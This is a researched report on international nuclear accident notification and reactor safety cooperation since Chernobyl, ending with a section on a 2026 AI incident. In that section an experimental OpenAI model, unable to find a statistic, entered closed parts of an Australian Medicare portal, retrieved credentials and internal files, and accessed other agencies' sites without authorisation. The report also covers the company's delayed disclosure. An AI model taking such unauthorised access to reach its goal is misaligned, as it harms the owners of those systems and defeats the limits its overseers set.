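| Exercise | What it tested | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| ConvEx-1a, February 2024 | Communication channels | 119 contact points |
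| ConvEx-1b, August 2024 | Communication channels | 123 contact points |
| ConvEx-2c, October 2024 | Response to a simulated emergency, hosted by Pakistan | 47 states, 2 international organisations |
| ConvEx-2g, February 2025 | Informing the public | 28 countries |
| ConvEx-3, June 2025 | Severe reactor accident, hosted by Romania | Over 75 countries, 10 international organisations |

The Romanian exercise lasted 36 hours and simulated a large radioactive release from the Cernavodă nuclear power plant. According to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025), the scenario also included cyberattacks and threats to the plant's physical security. Bulgaria and Moldova practised coordinating protective measures across their borders with Romania, and field teams from eight countries measured radiation after a simulated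 request for help. The Nuclear Energy Agency's task was to survey what governments elsewhere were doing to protect people.

The worst result came from the simplest test, which asked contact points to confirm a message. Only 42 per cent did so in 2024, down from 51 per cent in 2023, according to the IAEA's annual safety review. A country can have several contact points, and an official may read a message without confirming it, so this doesn't mean that most countries would miss a warning. It is still a poor result for offices that are supposed to answer at any hour. When governments assessed their own preparedness, they reported the least progress on staffing their response organisations and on managing radioactive waste in an emergency.

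Exercises also don't test whether a government will admit to an accident, which was the hardest part in 1986. Romania volunteered to host one, and its officials had no reason to delay the simulated warning.

The IAEA holds a level 3 exercise every three to five years. Mexico hosted one in 2008 and Morocco hosted one in 2013, according to Martincic, who led the evaluation of the Moroccan exercise. The IAEA reported at the time that the 2021 exercise simulated a large release from the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates. A drone attack damaged equipment at the plant five years later.

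### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted over the next few days. Japan informed the IAEA on the first day, before any large release. The UN's scientific committee on radiation later estimated that 6 to 20 petabecquerels of caesium-137 escaped into the air, compared with about 85 from Chernobyl. Winds carried most of the Fukushima release out over the Pacific. The organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests detected traces of it in eastern Russia on 14 March and on the American west coast two days later.

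Foreign governments had been warned, but the information that followed was slow and incomplete. On 15 March the IAEA's Director General, Yukiya Amano, a former Japanese diplomat, publicly asked Japan for more timely and detailed information, and he soon flew to Tokyo to press for it. Japanese officials gave computer forecasts of the fallout's path to the American military on 14 March but didn't show any to the Japanese public until 23 March. They first rated the accident 4 on the seven-point international scale, then raised the rating to 5 a week after the earthquake and to 7, the same as Chernobyl, on 12 April. The plant's owner, TEPCO, confirmed only in May that the cores had melted.

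Other governments made their own judgements in the meantime. The United States advised its citizens to stay at least 80 km from the plant, while Japan's evacuation order covered a 20 km radius. Officials couldn't provide some of the missing information because the tsunami had knocked out the plant's power and many of its instruments, but they also withheld fallout forecasts that they had.

A separate dispute arose after TEPCO began, on 4 April, to discharge about 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea to make room for far more contaminated water. South Korea complained that Japan hadn't told it beforehand. Japan could argue that such weak contamination would not matter for safety in another country and so fell below the convention's trigger. A neighbouring country whose people eat fish from the same waters would still want to know, and the trigger doesn't settle which view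 should prevail.

During the accident, the IAEA mostly passed on what Japan told it. That September its members asked it to analyse emergencies itself and forecast how they might develop. The reactor diagrams and regular assessment exercises help it do this, but it still needs data from the country that has the accident.

### The ruthenium cloud, 2017

At the end of September 2017, radioactive ruthenium-106 began to appear in air filters across Europe. Almost no other radioactive substances arrived with it. A damaged reactor would have released many others, so scientists suspected a plant that reprocesses used nuclear fuel.

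No state reported an accident. The IAEA asked its members for measurements and for any event that might explain them, but none named a source. In November the French radiation institute, IRSN, calculated from the weather that the release had probably come from somewhere between the Volga and the Urals. Later that month Russia's weather service published readings from September. At Argayash, near the Mayak reprocessing complex in the southern Urals, the level had been 986 times the previous month's. Mayak denied responsibility. A Russian commission suggested that a satellite carrying ruthenium had burned up in the atmosphere, but the IAEA had found no satellite that matched this explanation.

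Olivier Masson of IRSN and dozens of colleagues published more than 1,300 measurements in the journal PNAS in 2019. They estimated that about 250 terabecquerels had escaped on 25 or 26 September and identified Mayak as the most likely source, a conclusion Russia has never accepted.

The convention's wording gave Russia a better defence than the one it used. Even the highest concentrations outside Russia, measured in Romania, were harmless, so Russia could have acknowledged a release and argued that it did not meet the trigger. But the trigger also covers possible harm, and on the day of the release nobody could have been sure how far the material would travel or how much would reach a foreign city. IRSN judged that an accident of this size in France would have required measures to protect people within a few kilometres of the site. The compromise that Italy, Austria and Switzerland proposed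 in 1986 would have required a state that took such measures to report the accident, but the Russian authorities seem to have taken none.

### Nyonoksa, 2019

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. The defence ministry said radiation was normal. Officials in Severodvinsk, a city about 30 km away, posted a notice on the city's website reporting a brief rise in radiation, then removed it. Two days after the explosion, Rosatom said its staff had been working on an isotope power source, a device that produces energy from radioactive decay. The Russian weather service later reported that radiation in Severodvinsk had briefly reached 4 to 16 times its usual level. Doctors in Arkhangelsk told reporters that nobody had warned them some of the injured were contaminated.

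Russia is not known to have sent a notice under the convention. The test-ban organisation's seismic and sound sensors recorded the blast, and in the following days Norway found tiny amounts of radioactive iodine near the Russian border but couldn't prove where they came from. Late in August the Russian weather service published a list of short-lived substances from its samples, which a working reactor produces but an isotope power source doesn't. In October an American diplomat told the United Nations that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered missile from the seabed.

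The two accounts have different legal consequences. If Rosatom's description was right, the binding rules didn't apply to the accident, because they cover isotope power sources only in spacecraft, and only Russia's voluntary promise of 1986 applied. If the American description was right, the convention probably covered the missile's reactor, though Russia could still have argued that such a small release didn't matter abroad.

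Outside evidence was also easier to suppress than in 1986. Two Russian stations in the test-ban network stopped sending radiation data two days after the explosion, and two more followed. Russia said sending the data was voluntary. If a network relies on stations in the country where the accident happened, it may lose its most useful readings just when other countries need them.

### Nuclear sites in wartime

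Russian forces have held the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe, since early March 2022. The Notification Convention covers facilities under a state's "jurisdiction or control", which here describes both Ukraine, which owns the plant, and Russia, which controls it. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) says that Russia's presence prevents the Ukrainian authorities from regulating the plant effectively. If Russia reported an accident there, many governments would see the notice partly as a claim to the plant.

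The IAEA has dealt with this by keeping its own staff at the plant since September 2022. It also has staff at Ukraine's three other nuclear power plants and at Chernobyl. The staff can report explosions and damage directly to Vienna, but for much else they depend on what the plant's managers tell them or let them see. The job is also dangerous. In December 2024 a drone severely damaged an agency vehicle while teams were changing over, according to an IAEA statement.

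Zaporizhzhia's six reactors are shut down but still need electricity for cooling. Early in June 2026, the plant lost outside power for 15 hours, the 18th such loss of the war, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA warning after drone hits used fuel facility near Chernobyl* (2026). The 19th followed within days, after an attack on a nearby substation. Sweden Herald's *No electricity at Zaporizhia nuclear power plant after attack, IAEA says* (2026) reports that it was unclear who was responsible. On 20 August the plant lost its last power line again. More than 11 days later it was still running on diesel generators, and fighting had prevented a fuel delivery planned for May, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA concern over diesel supply for Zaporizhzhia generators* (2026). A strike in October killed a Zaporizhzhia employee, and in November the IAEA was still asking both sides to stop military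 operations around nuclear plants, according to Blackshaw's *Fears of ‘serious nuclear accident’ in Ukraine as atomic experts beg ‘stop’* (2026).

None of these power losses is known to have released radioactive material. But the convention also applies when a release is "likely to occur", and a release becomes more likely as a plant runs short of diesel. Governments have never agreed how likely it must be before the convention applies. At Zaporizhzhia, the agency's public updates have made the question less urgent, because other countries learn about the fuel supply from them anyway.

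On 14 February 2025, a drone set fire to the shelter over Chernobyl's destroyed reactor. The IAEA's team there heard the explosion, and the agency announced the attack the same day. Radiation levels stayed normal, but inspectors later found that the shelter could no longer reliably confine the radioactive material inside. In June 2026, another drone badly damaged a building at a nearby storage site for used nuclear fuel.

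Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Esfahan on 22 June. The IAEA knew of the attacks at once and stayed in constant contact with Iran's nuclear regulator. On 27 June it reported normal radiation levels in the Gulf region, based on readings from the 48 countries then in its radiation monitoring network, IRMIS. Readings from Iran's neighbours supported its account that nothing dangerous had crossed the border, so Iran had no clear duty to warn them.

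The channel failed during new attacks in 2026. On 2 March the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told its Board that the Centre had been trying to contact the Iranian regulator but had received no response (IAEA, 2026). He added that the war was limiting communications, so the silence may not have been deliberate. Neighbouring countries had again measured no rise in radiation.

Iran was reporting again within weeks. In March a projectile struck about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, according to World Nuclear News' *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*. In April Iran told the agency about a fourth strike near the plant, which killed a guard, according to UN News' *UN nuclear agency chief ‘deeply concerned’ by reports of latest attack* (2026). The agency then used satellite images to confirm recent strikes, including one 75 metres from the edge of the site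 (Reuters, 2026). The images showed that the plant itself was undamaged.

Iran has been much less open about the sites attacked in June 2025. The IAEA (2026) stated that by June 2026 it had gone almost a year without access to them and couldn't verify where 440 kg of highly enriched uranium was. Iran's duty to allow access comes from its inspection agreement, not from the Notification Convention. But the effect on a neighbouring country is similar to that of a failure to notify, because nobody outside Iran can tell what might escape if another strike hit those sites.

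Other plants came under attack in 2026. On 17 May a drone damaged an electrical installation at Barakah. The plant had to use diesel generators, but radiation stayed normal. On 17 September another drone hit a cooling tower at Russia's Kursk plant. The IAEA announced this the next day without saying who had informed it, and Rosatom confirmed it later (Turan, 2026, *IAEA says cooling tower at Russia’s Kursk Nuclear Power Plant hit*).

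### Why warnings fail

The Nuclear Energy Agency lists Japan, Russia, Ukraine and Iran as parties to the Notification Convention, so the gaps in these cases didn't come from states staying outside it.

| Case | Release | Outside evidence | Report by the responsible state | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima, 2011 | 6–20 petabecquerels of caesium-137 into the air | Test-ban stations in Russia and the United States | First day, with details much later | Incomplete information; unclear trigger for the water |
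| Ruthenium-106, 2017 | About 250 terabecquerels | Air filters and wind calculations | None | Denial, made easier by an unclear trigger |
| Nyonoksa, 2019 | Small, exact amount unknown | Blast sensors; possibly iodine in Norway | No known formal notice | Military secrecy |
| Zaporizhzhia, since 2022 | None known | IAEA staff on site | Information from both sides | Ukraine does not control the plant |
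| Iran, early March 2026 | None detected | Neighbours' radiation monitors | No reply at first | Communications cut, perhaps by the war |

Air filters detected the ruthenium release within days, but it took about six weeks to identify the region and nearly two years to publish the detailed case against Mayak. That is far too slow for people who need to know whether to stay indoors. Filters also can't show that a plant is about to run out of diesel. To learn that, other countries need somebody at the site. The IAEA has staff on site in Ukraine because Ukraine wanted them there and Russia, after negotiations, let them in. The agency had no right to send staff to Mayak or Nyonoksa.

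The convention's military gap matters less than is often assumed. Russia would probably have kept Nyonoksa secret even under a treaty that covered weapons, since it could still have disputed what had exploded and whether the release mattered abroad. A clearer trigger for reporting would have helped more in the ruthenium case. It would have removed the excuse that harmless levels abroad required no report, though a state could still have denied that anything had happened.

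### Reports that never become news

These cases may give too bleak a picture, because journalists rarely write about a warning that arrived on time and turned out not to matter. The IAEA encourages states to go beyond the convention and report smaller events that might worry the public, as Japan did on New Year's Day 2024. That year the agency also dealt with a radioactive source found in a storm drain at Liberia's largest hospital.

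The numbers partly support this defence. In 2024 the agency learned of 178 events that involved, or might have involved, nuclear or radiological facilities or activities, about as many as in other recent years. But that total includes events it noticed through earthquake alerts or the press. From July 2024 to June 2025, member states themselves reported 35 events through USIE, and the site carried more than 220 posts about Ukraine.

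So governments use the channel when nothing terrible has happened, which keeps the forms, passwords and telephone numbers working. This is little evidence of what they would do after an accident they wanted to hide, because reporting that a plant has survived an earthquake does a government no harm and may even improve its reputation. Outsiders also can't check whether states report everything they should, because USIE is confidential.

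Reports that embarrass the sender are better evidence. In June 2008 Slovenia shut down its Krško reactor because of a coolant leak and alerted its neighbours and the European Union within hours. Officials mistakenly used a form that described the event as an exercise, and Austria complained. Nothing harmful escaped, and the mistake attracted more attention than the leak, but Slovenia had sent the warning without waiting for a foreign laboratory to detect radiation.

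A fire in October 2026 at a nuclear laboratory at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina shows how much is still left to a government's discretion. The fire caused an unfiltered release at ground level, according to *Nuclear emergency warning after radioactive material released in fire at nuke site* (Hassel and Beeson, 2026). Officials announced the emergency publicly and said they had found no contamination outside the affected facility. On those facts, the United States had no duty to notify other countries. But aviation authorities restricted flights because of a "nuclear incident", and foreign officials who read that would reasonably have checked USIE for a message.

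## Moving from warning to prevention: reactor safety cooperation after 1986

Neither of the 1986 conventions obliges a government to make a reactor safer. After the accident, states took five months to agree on warnings but more than eight years to agree on a reactor safety treaty, which entered into force two years later. The reactor next to the one that exploded was still producing electricity in autumn 2000.

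| Date | Time after the explosion | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 26 September 1986 | 5 months | States adopt the Notification and Assistance Conventions |
| 21 September 1988 | 2 years 5 months | States adopt a protocol linking the liability treaties |
| 15 May 1989 | 3 years | Plant operators found their own association, WANO |
| 1990 | 4 years | The INES severity scale comes into use |
| July 1992 | 6 years 2 months | The G7 offers a safety programme for Soviet-designed reactors |
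| November 1992 | 6 years 7 months | The IAEA publishes a revised account of the accident |
| 17 June 1994 | 8 years 2 months | States adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety |
| 24 October 1996 | 10 years 6 months | That convention enters into force |
| 15 December 2000 | 14 years 8 months | The last reactor at Chernobyl closes |
| 31 December 2009 | 23 years 8 months | The last RBMK in the European Union closes |

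A warning costs a government little beyond embarrassment. Making a reactor safe is expensive, and closing it can leave a country short of electricity.

### What engineers changed in the RBMK

Soviet engineers started to change the remaining RBMKs soon after the accident, long before outsiders had an accurate explanation of it. In November 1992 the IAEA listed the main changes in INSAG-7, a report by its International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group:

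| Weakness in 1986 | Change |
|---|---|
| More steam in the core raised the power | Up to 90 fixed absorbers in the core, with fuel enriched to 2.4 per cent to compensate |
| Control rods could raise the power as they entered | New rods with longer absorbing sections and no column of water near the bottom |
| Rods took 18 seconds to enter fully | 12 seconds, plus a fast system with 24 extra rods |
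| No rule against running at very low power | A minimum of 700 megawatts of heat (the 1986 test began at 200) |
| Staff could easily bypass the emergency protection | A bypass needs two keys |
| Operators couldn't readily see how much control the rods still gave them | A numerical display in the control room |

The water in an RBMK mostly absorbs neutrons, so when it turns to steam, more neutrons are left to split atoms. With fixed absorbers in the core, the water does a smaller share of the absorbing, so losing it speeds up the reaction less.

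Engineers measure the effect in units of β, the small fraction of neutrons that appear after a delay. If reactivity rises by more than 1 β, the chain reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, and the power rises too fast to control. Losing all the cooling water from an RBMK with its normal mix of fresh and used fuel could add 4 to 5 β. The new fast rods subtract more than 2 β in under 2.5 seconds, and the designers calculated that this was enough to counter a complete loss of water. The absorbers and the new fuel must therefore have cut the effect by more than half.

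INSAG had not checked most of this itself and repeatedly wrote that it "has been told" of a change. It also warned that operators could lose the benefit of the richer fuel by leaving it in the core for longer. As of August 1986, the Soviet Union had announced no plans to enclose the other RBMKs in steel and concrete, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, although IAEA analysts believed that such a structure would have greatly reduced the release at Chernobyl.

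### How the official explanation changed

INSAG's first report, published in September 1986, blamed the accident almost entirely on the plant's staff, as the Soviet specialists had. The specialists had not told INSAG about the flaw in the control rods. Nuclear Engineering International later described how Western nuclear experts repeated the Soviet emphasis on human error while stressing how different their own reactors were. This account suited the Western industry as well as Moscow, since it gave nobody a reason to doubt reactors outside the Soviet Union.

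INSAG-7 withdrew several of the accusations. No rule in 1986 had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts or using all eight main pumps at once, and the chief engineer had approved switching off the emergency cooling. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the problem with the rods in 1983. The organisation responsible for the design had told every RBMK plant that it would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but it never did.

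Much of this came from a Soviet commission that reported in 1991. Its members had noticed that the official explanation, which blamed only the staff, did not account for why engineers had changed so much of the reactor after the accident.

INSAG still faulted the operators for withdrawing almost all the control rods so far that the rods could not stop the reactor quickly, and for changing the test on the spot when they couldn't reach the planned power. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had supervised the test and gone to prison for it, thought even the revised account was wrong. In Nuclear Engineering International, he disputed its claim that the water had entered the core too close to boiling, and said he had already raised this objection with the IAEA in 1987. He had an obvious interest in the answer, but INSAG conceded that the exact sequence of events might never be known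 for certain.

The false explanation probably did not delay the repairs much, because Soviet engineers knew the true one. It did more harm abroad, where governments had no sound basis for judging whether the other RBMKs were safe.

### Operators, a severity scale and visiting experts

Nuclear operators organised themselves faster than governments did. On 15 May 1989 nearly all of the world's roughly 150 operators, from 31 countries, met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), according to the Los Angeles Times' *P.M. Briefing*. Lord Marshall, who ran Britain's state electricity generator, told them it was sad that they had "needed accidents" to see the need.

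WANO copied many of its methods from a body that US operators had set up after Three Mile Island, as World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* explains. Members report problems to a shared database and send experts to review one another's plants. Chernobyl's managers had no such system and had never heard about the Leningrad accident. By its own count, WANO now has more than 125 members running over 460 reactors. It keeps its plant reviews confidential, which makes operators more willing to be frank but prevents neighbouring countries from reading the results.

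In 1990 the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), mainly to help the public understand how serious an event was. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only accidents rated level 7, while Three Mile Island and Goiânia are rated level 5. Each country rates its own events, and no level triggers a duty to warn anyone, so INES did not clarify the vague wording of the Notification Convention.

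In 1983, three years before the accident, the IAEA began sending teams to review how power plants were run. It has also reviewed national regulators since 1992. That year, according to the agency, it also began a safety programme for RBMKs at the former Soviet Union's request. As before 1986, the review missions are only advisory and need the government's agreement.

### Who paid for safety in the East

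Governments first returned to the question of who pays for damage in another country, which they had left open in 1986. Two groups of states had liability treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 in western Europe and the Vienna Convention of 1963 elsewhere. Victims in one group could not claim under the other group's treaty. The Joint Protocol of September 1988, which entered into force in April 1992, allowed such claims once both the victim's country and the country where the accident happened had joined it. The protocol would not have helped the farmers who lost produce in 1986, because the Soviet Union belonged to neither treaty.

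Funding to prevent damage became urgent when the Soviet Union broke up and its reactors passed to new states with little money. In July 1992 the Group of Seven (G7), made up of the large Western economies and Japan, offered a programme for Soviet-designed plants. According to the G7's *Munich Economic Summit Declaration* (1992), the programme would start with better operation, quick technical improvements and stronger regulators. The G7 would later consider upgrading newer plants and replacing the less safe ones with other energy sources.

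The donors disagreed about who should control the money. The Independent reported that the Europeans wanted a large common effort, while the United States, Canada and Japan preferred to deal directly with each country. Savill (1992), in *G7 Meeting in Munich*, put the first instalment at $700 million and reported that the American company Westinghouse and France's Framatome were competing for the contracts. One European official spoke of "commercial competition and greed", but thought the Germans were genuinely frightened. The donors compromised on a fund that they would run by consensus, for work that direct aid did not cover.

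The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which finances projects in former communist countries, opened this fund, the Nuclear Safety Account, in 1993. Britain gave £8.25 million, according to Hansard (1993). The European Community gave 20 million ecus (the unit that preceded the euro), then the largest contribution, according to CORDIS's *ECU 20 million for nuclear safety*. By the end of 2023, the account had received just over €440 million from contributors including Russia and Ukraine, according to the EBRD's *Nuclear Safety Account*.

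Far more money went through other channels. By 2010 the United States had spent over $770 million on nuclear safety in the region and the European Union over $1.9 billion, according to *Nuclear Safety* (2010), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditor.

European governments feared that repairs would keep the worst reactors running. They therefore insisted that any aid for the most dangerous types depend on a plan to close them early, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 29 March 1994 on the conclusion of an Agreement* (1994). The condition did not work well in Russia. The Moscow Times' *EBRD Offers Safety Loan* reported that the EBRD provided 30 million ecus for the two oldest RBMKs near St Petersburg and 45 million for four other old reactors. The two RBMKs ran until 2018 and 2020. Russia had also promised Western companies that they would not be liable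 for a nuclear accident, so people living nearby bore some of the risk of a faulty repair.

Closing Chernobyl took four years of negotiation. By early 1995 the European Union had offered Ukraine 100 million ecus in grants and 400 million in loans, according to the White House (1995). On 13 April President Leonid Kuchma promised to close the plant by 2000 and asked for more aid. The G7, the European Commission and Ukraine signed an agreement in Ottawa on 20 December. It was worth about $500 million in grants and $1.8 billion in projected investment, according to Hansard (1996). Most of the $1.8 billion was in loans, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *G-7 Pressure Ends in Deal to Close Chernobyl* (1995).

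Ukraine's leaders later said they would keep the plant open until the money arrived. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Russia's atomic energy minister called this "nuclear blackmail". He had a point, but Ukraine needed the electricity and had inherited the reactors from the Soviet Union, which no longer existed. Kuchma finally announced the closing date in Kyiv in June 2000, and Clinton, standing beside him, welcomed the decision (Clinton, 2000, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

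The European Union had more leverage over countries that wanted to join it. It required Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia to close eight old Soviet-designed reactors, including both RBMKs at Ignalina, which they did between 2002 and 2009. The European Court of Auditors' *EU nuclear decommissioning assistance programmes in Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia* (2016) put EU support at €3.8 billion by 2020 and the cost of dismantling the reactors at €5.7 billion or more, or double that with final disposal of the waste. The auditors also found that the aid gave the three countries too little incentive to finish on time. Lithuania had postponed its completion date by nine years, to 2038.

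### A safety treaty without inspectors

Diplomats and experts began drafting a safety treaty at the IAEA in May 1992. A year later, the GAO asked representatives of 24 states what the treaty should contain, and reported their answers in *Nuclear Safety* (1993). Twenty-one states, including the United States, wanted general principles and opposed having any international body enforce them. The other three had no nuclear power plants, but their neighbours did. They wanted binding technical standards and a body to check compliance, and two of them wanted compulsory inspections.

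The majority's main argument was sovereignty. Its members also said that reactors differed too much for one set of detailed rules, that turning standards into treaty language would take years, and that governments would agree only on a standard lower than many already applied at home. Two of the three dissenters rejected that last argument. They were probably right, because a treaty can set a minimum and let states exceed it, and the point was to raise the worst reactors to that minimum. The majority had a better argument about membership. The countries with the most dangerous reactors could not have met strict standards quickly, so they would probably have stayed out.

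The result was the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), which covers only civilian nuclear power plants on land. Most of the representatives had wanted it to cover more, such as radioactive waste. The convention requires each party to license and inspect its plants, give its regulator enough money and authority, and keep the regulator effectively separate from bodies that promote nuclear power. Each party must also review old plants and urgently make all "reasonably practicable" improvements. If a party can't make a plant safe enough, it should plan to close the plant, but it may consider its need for electricity when choosing the date.

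The Convention on Nuclear Safety contains two duties that the Notification Convention lacks. Operators must report significant incidents to their regulator in good time, so a plant manager who fails to do so puts the state at odds with the treaty. Neighbouring states must also receive the information they need for emergency planning, a requirement that several governments had tried to include in the Notification Convention in 1986.

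The convention needed 22 ratifications to enter into force, including 17 from states with a reactor. This rule was much stricter than the three consents required in 1986. It helps explain why the convention took more than two years to enter into force, but it also ensured that countries with reactors were among the first members. By 2010 every country with a working power reactor had joined.

Every three years each party writes a report on how it has carried out its duties. The other parties send written questions about it, more than 4,000 in total before the 2008 meeting. The parties then meet in Vienna in six groups, with the countries that have the most reactors placed in different groups. Each country presents its report and answers further questions. The discussions are confidential, and the public gets only a summary. A party that performs badly faces criticism from the others but no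 penalty, and the convention doesn't provide for a court or arbitrator to settle disputes.

### The attempt to amend it after Fukushima

In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a binding amendment. Designers would have to aim to prevent any release that caused long-term contamination outside a plant, and the most important sentence extended this aim to existing plants. At a review meeting in spring 2014, two-thirds of the parties voting agreed to hold a conference on the amendment. A working group under Argentina's ambassador, Rafael Grossi, met eight times to prepare. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), its participants decided that the conference should work by consensus. Any major nuclear state could therefore block the amendment.

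The United States and Russia both opposed the Swiss amendment, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*. *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* reports that American officials thought years of ratification votes would distract governments from the existing reviews. Hans Wanner, Switzerland's chief nuclear regulator, said that many countries also feared the cost of refitting old plants. Both explanations are plausible, and they support each other, since a parliament is less likely to ratify an expensive amendment.

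On 9 February 2015 the parties instead unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety. It applies the Swiss aim to new plants. For old ones, it calls for regular assessments and for "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements "in a timely manner". This wording added little, because the convention already required reasonably practicable improvements to older plants "as a matter of urgency". The parties' commitment to report on these principles at review meetings, starting with the next one, was more useful.

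Wanner called the declaration a success for nuclear safety worldwide in a statement from his own agency, ENSI, titled *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. But Bloomberg quoted him as saying that the goal had not been achieved. The second statement is closer to the truth for old reactors, which were the reason for the amendment.

### How much safer reactors became

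The evidence of improved safety is strongest for the physical changes. An RBMK with faster control rods and less sensitivity to steam is safer than the reactor that exploded, and a closed reactor with its fuel removed can't melt down. No RBMK has had another accident on that scale, but this is only limited evidence that the changes worked, because such accidents were rare even before them.

The main evidence on whether peer review works is the opinion of its participants, and officials who spend months writing reports have some reason to consider the work worthwhile. Nearly all of the 32 parties that answered a GAO survey for its 2010 report said the convention had helped to strengthen safety. Representatives of China and Pakistan said it had influenced their countries to make their regulators more independent. Questions from other parties led the United States to agree to discuss stricter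 radiation limits for workers and the public. But half of the respondents said the lack of measurable targets made the convention less useful, and more than three-quarters lacked the resources to send someone to every group. Fewer than half of the parties had published their 2008 reports on the IAEA's website.

Just over nine months after the GAO published these findings, three reactors melted down at Fukushima. Japan had already been through four rounds of peer review, and the plant's owner was a member of WANO. Japan's regulator still belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The convention's rule on separating regulation from promotion covered this problem, but the reviewers did not get it fixed, and an IAEA mission in 2007 judged the regulator to be independent in practice.

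Grossi told the 2015 conference that after the accident, nearly every party with nuclear power plants had reassessed them against extreme events or promised to. Review meetings helped spread the results, but governments had acted mainly because of the accident. Peer review seems to work well for regulators who want to improve and need ideas or support at home. Money and the prospect of EU membership have a better record when a government or company resists an expensive change.

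### Cooperation with Russia since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ended much of the cooperation that began in the 1990s. That spring the EBRD cut off Russia's access to its finance, and the Nuclear Energy Agency suspended Russia's membership. The arrangements that include nearly every nuclear country have survived. WANO still had its Moscow centre when World Nuclear News described plans for another in Shanghai, in *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows*. Russia also remains a party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, where other governments can criticise it in person, as Britain did in 2026 over the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. But the convention has no procedure that can make Russia leave the plant.

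The war has also damaged what the donors built. Governments and the EBRD had spent decades making the Chernobyl site safe, with more than €2.5 billion in international contributions, according to DevelopmentAid's *EBRD urges world to fund €500M repairs at Chornobyl*. A drone strike in February 2025, which the bank blames on Russia, disabled systems meant to make the site's shelter last a hundred years. The EBRD reported that it had almost €60 million available for work at the site and was seeking €500 million for repairs.

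## Disclosing an AI accident: the OpenAI case in Australia and the reporting laws

In June 2026, an AI model at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, entered non-public parts of an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI told the responsible agency on 10 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September. The event counts as an AI accident because nobody intended it and it concerned a government, but it is not known to have hurt anyone. It can be compared with the 1986 Chernobyl accident only in the delays before disclosure.

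### What the model did

*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's own account. The model was experimental and for internal use only, and it lacked some of the safeguards in the company's public products. Its task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figure, it entered the closed part of the Medicare statistics portal, which belongs to the agency Services Australia. There it ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics.

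OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The government said the portal was separate from the systems that handle Medicare claims and payments, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

OpenAI later named three more Australian bodies whose websites its models had used in unauthorised ways that month. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model obtained system settings and logs. At Victoria's health department, agents took survey totals that may or may not have been meant for the public. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, they tried and failed to get past access controls, and the data they downloaded seems to have been public.

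### The timeline

In Australian time, the notice came 83 days after the access. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November, puts the access at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia. The notice followed on 10 September. Albanese and most news reports dated the access to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States, and this makes the delay 84 days.

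The dates below come from those documents and from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian:

| Australian date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | 0 | The model enters the portal |
| By 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
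| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | 84 | Agency staff find the email |
| 15 September | 88 | They confirm the weakness and tell Australia's signals intelligence agency |
| About 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 22 September | 95 | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | 97 | Albanese tells the public |

### Why OpenAI took so long

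OpenAI apparently didn't know about the access for the first 54 days. It found out only because a different incident in July led it to search its old training and evaluation records, which covered billions of runs. The next 29 days of delay are harder to excuse. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account.

The resulting notice was short and partly wrong. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but in its public statement 18 days later, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company had waited four weeks to be thorough and still got an important fact wrong, so the wait did Australia little good.

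Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The Notification Convention reflected the same view forty years earlier by separating a bare first notice from the details that follow.

OpenAI also chose a poor route for its disclosure, writing to an address where the public can report security flaws even though its leaders had much better access to the government. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister at the time, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. According to Marles, Altman did not mention the incident.

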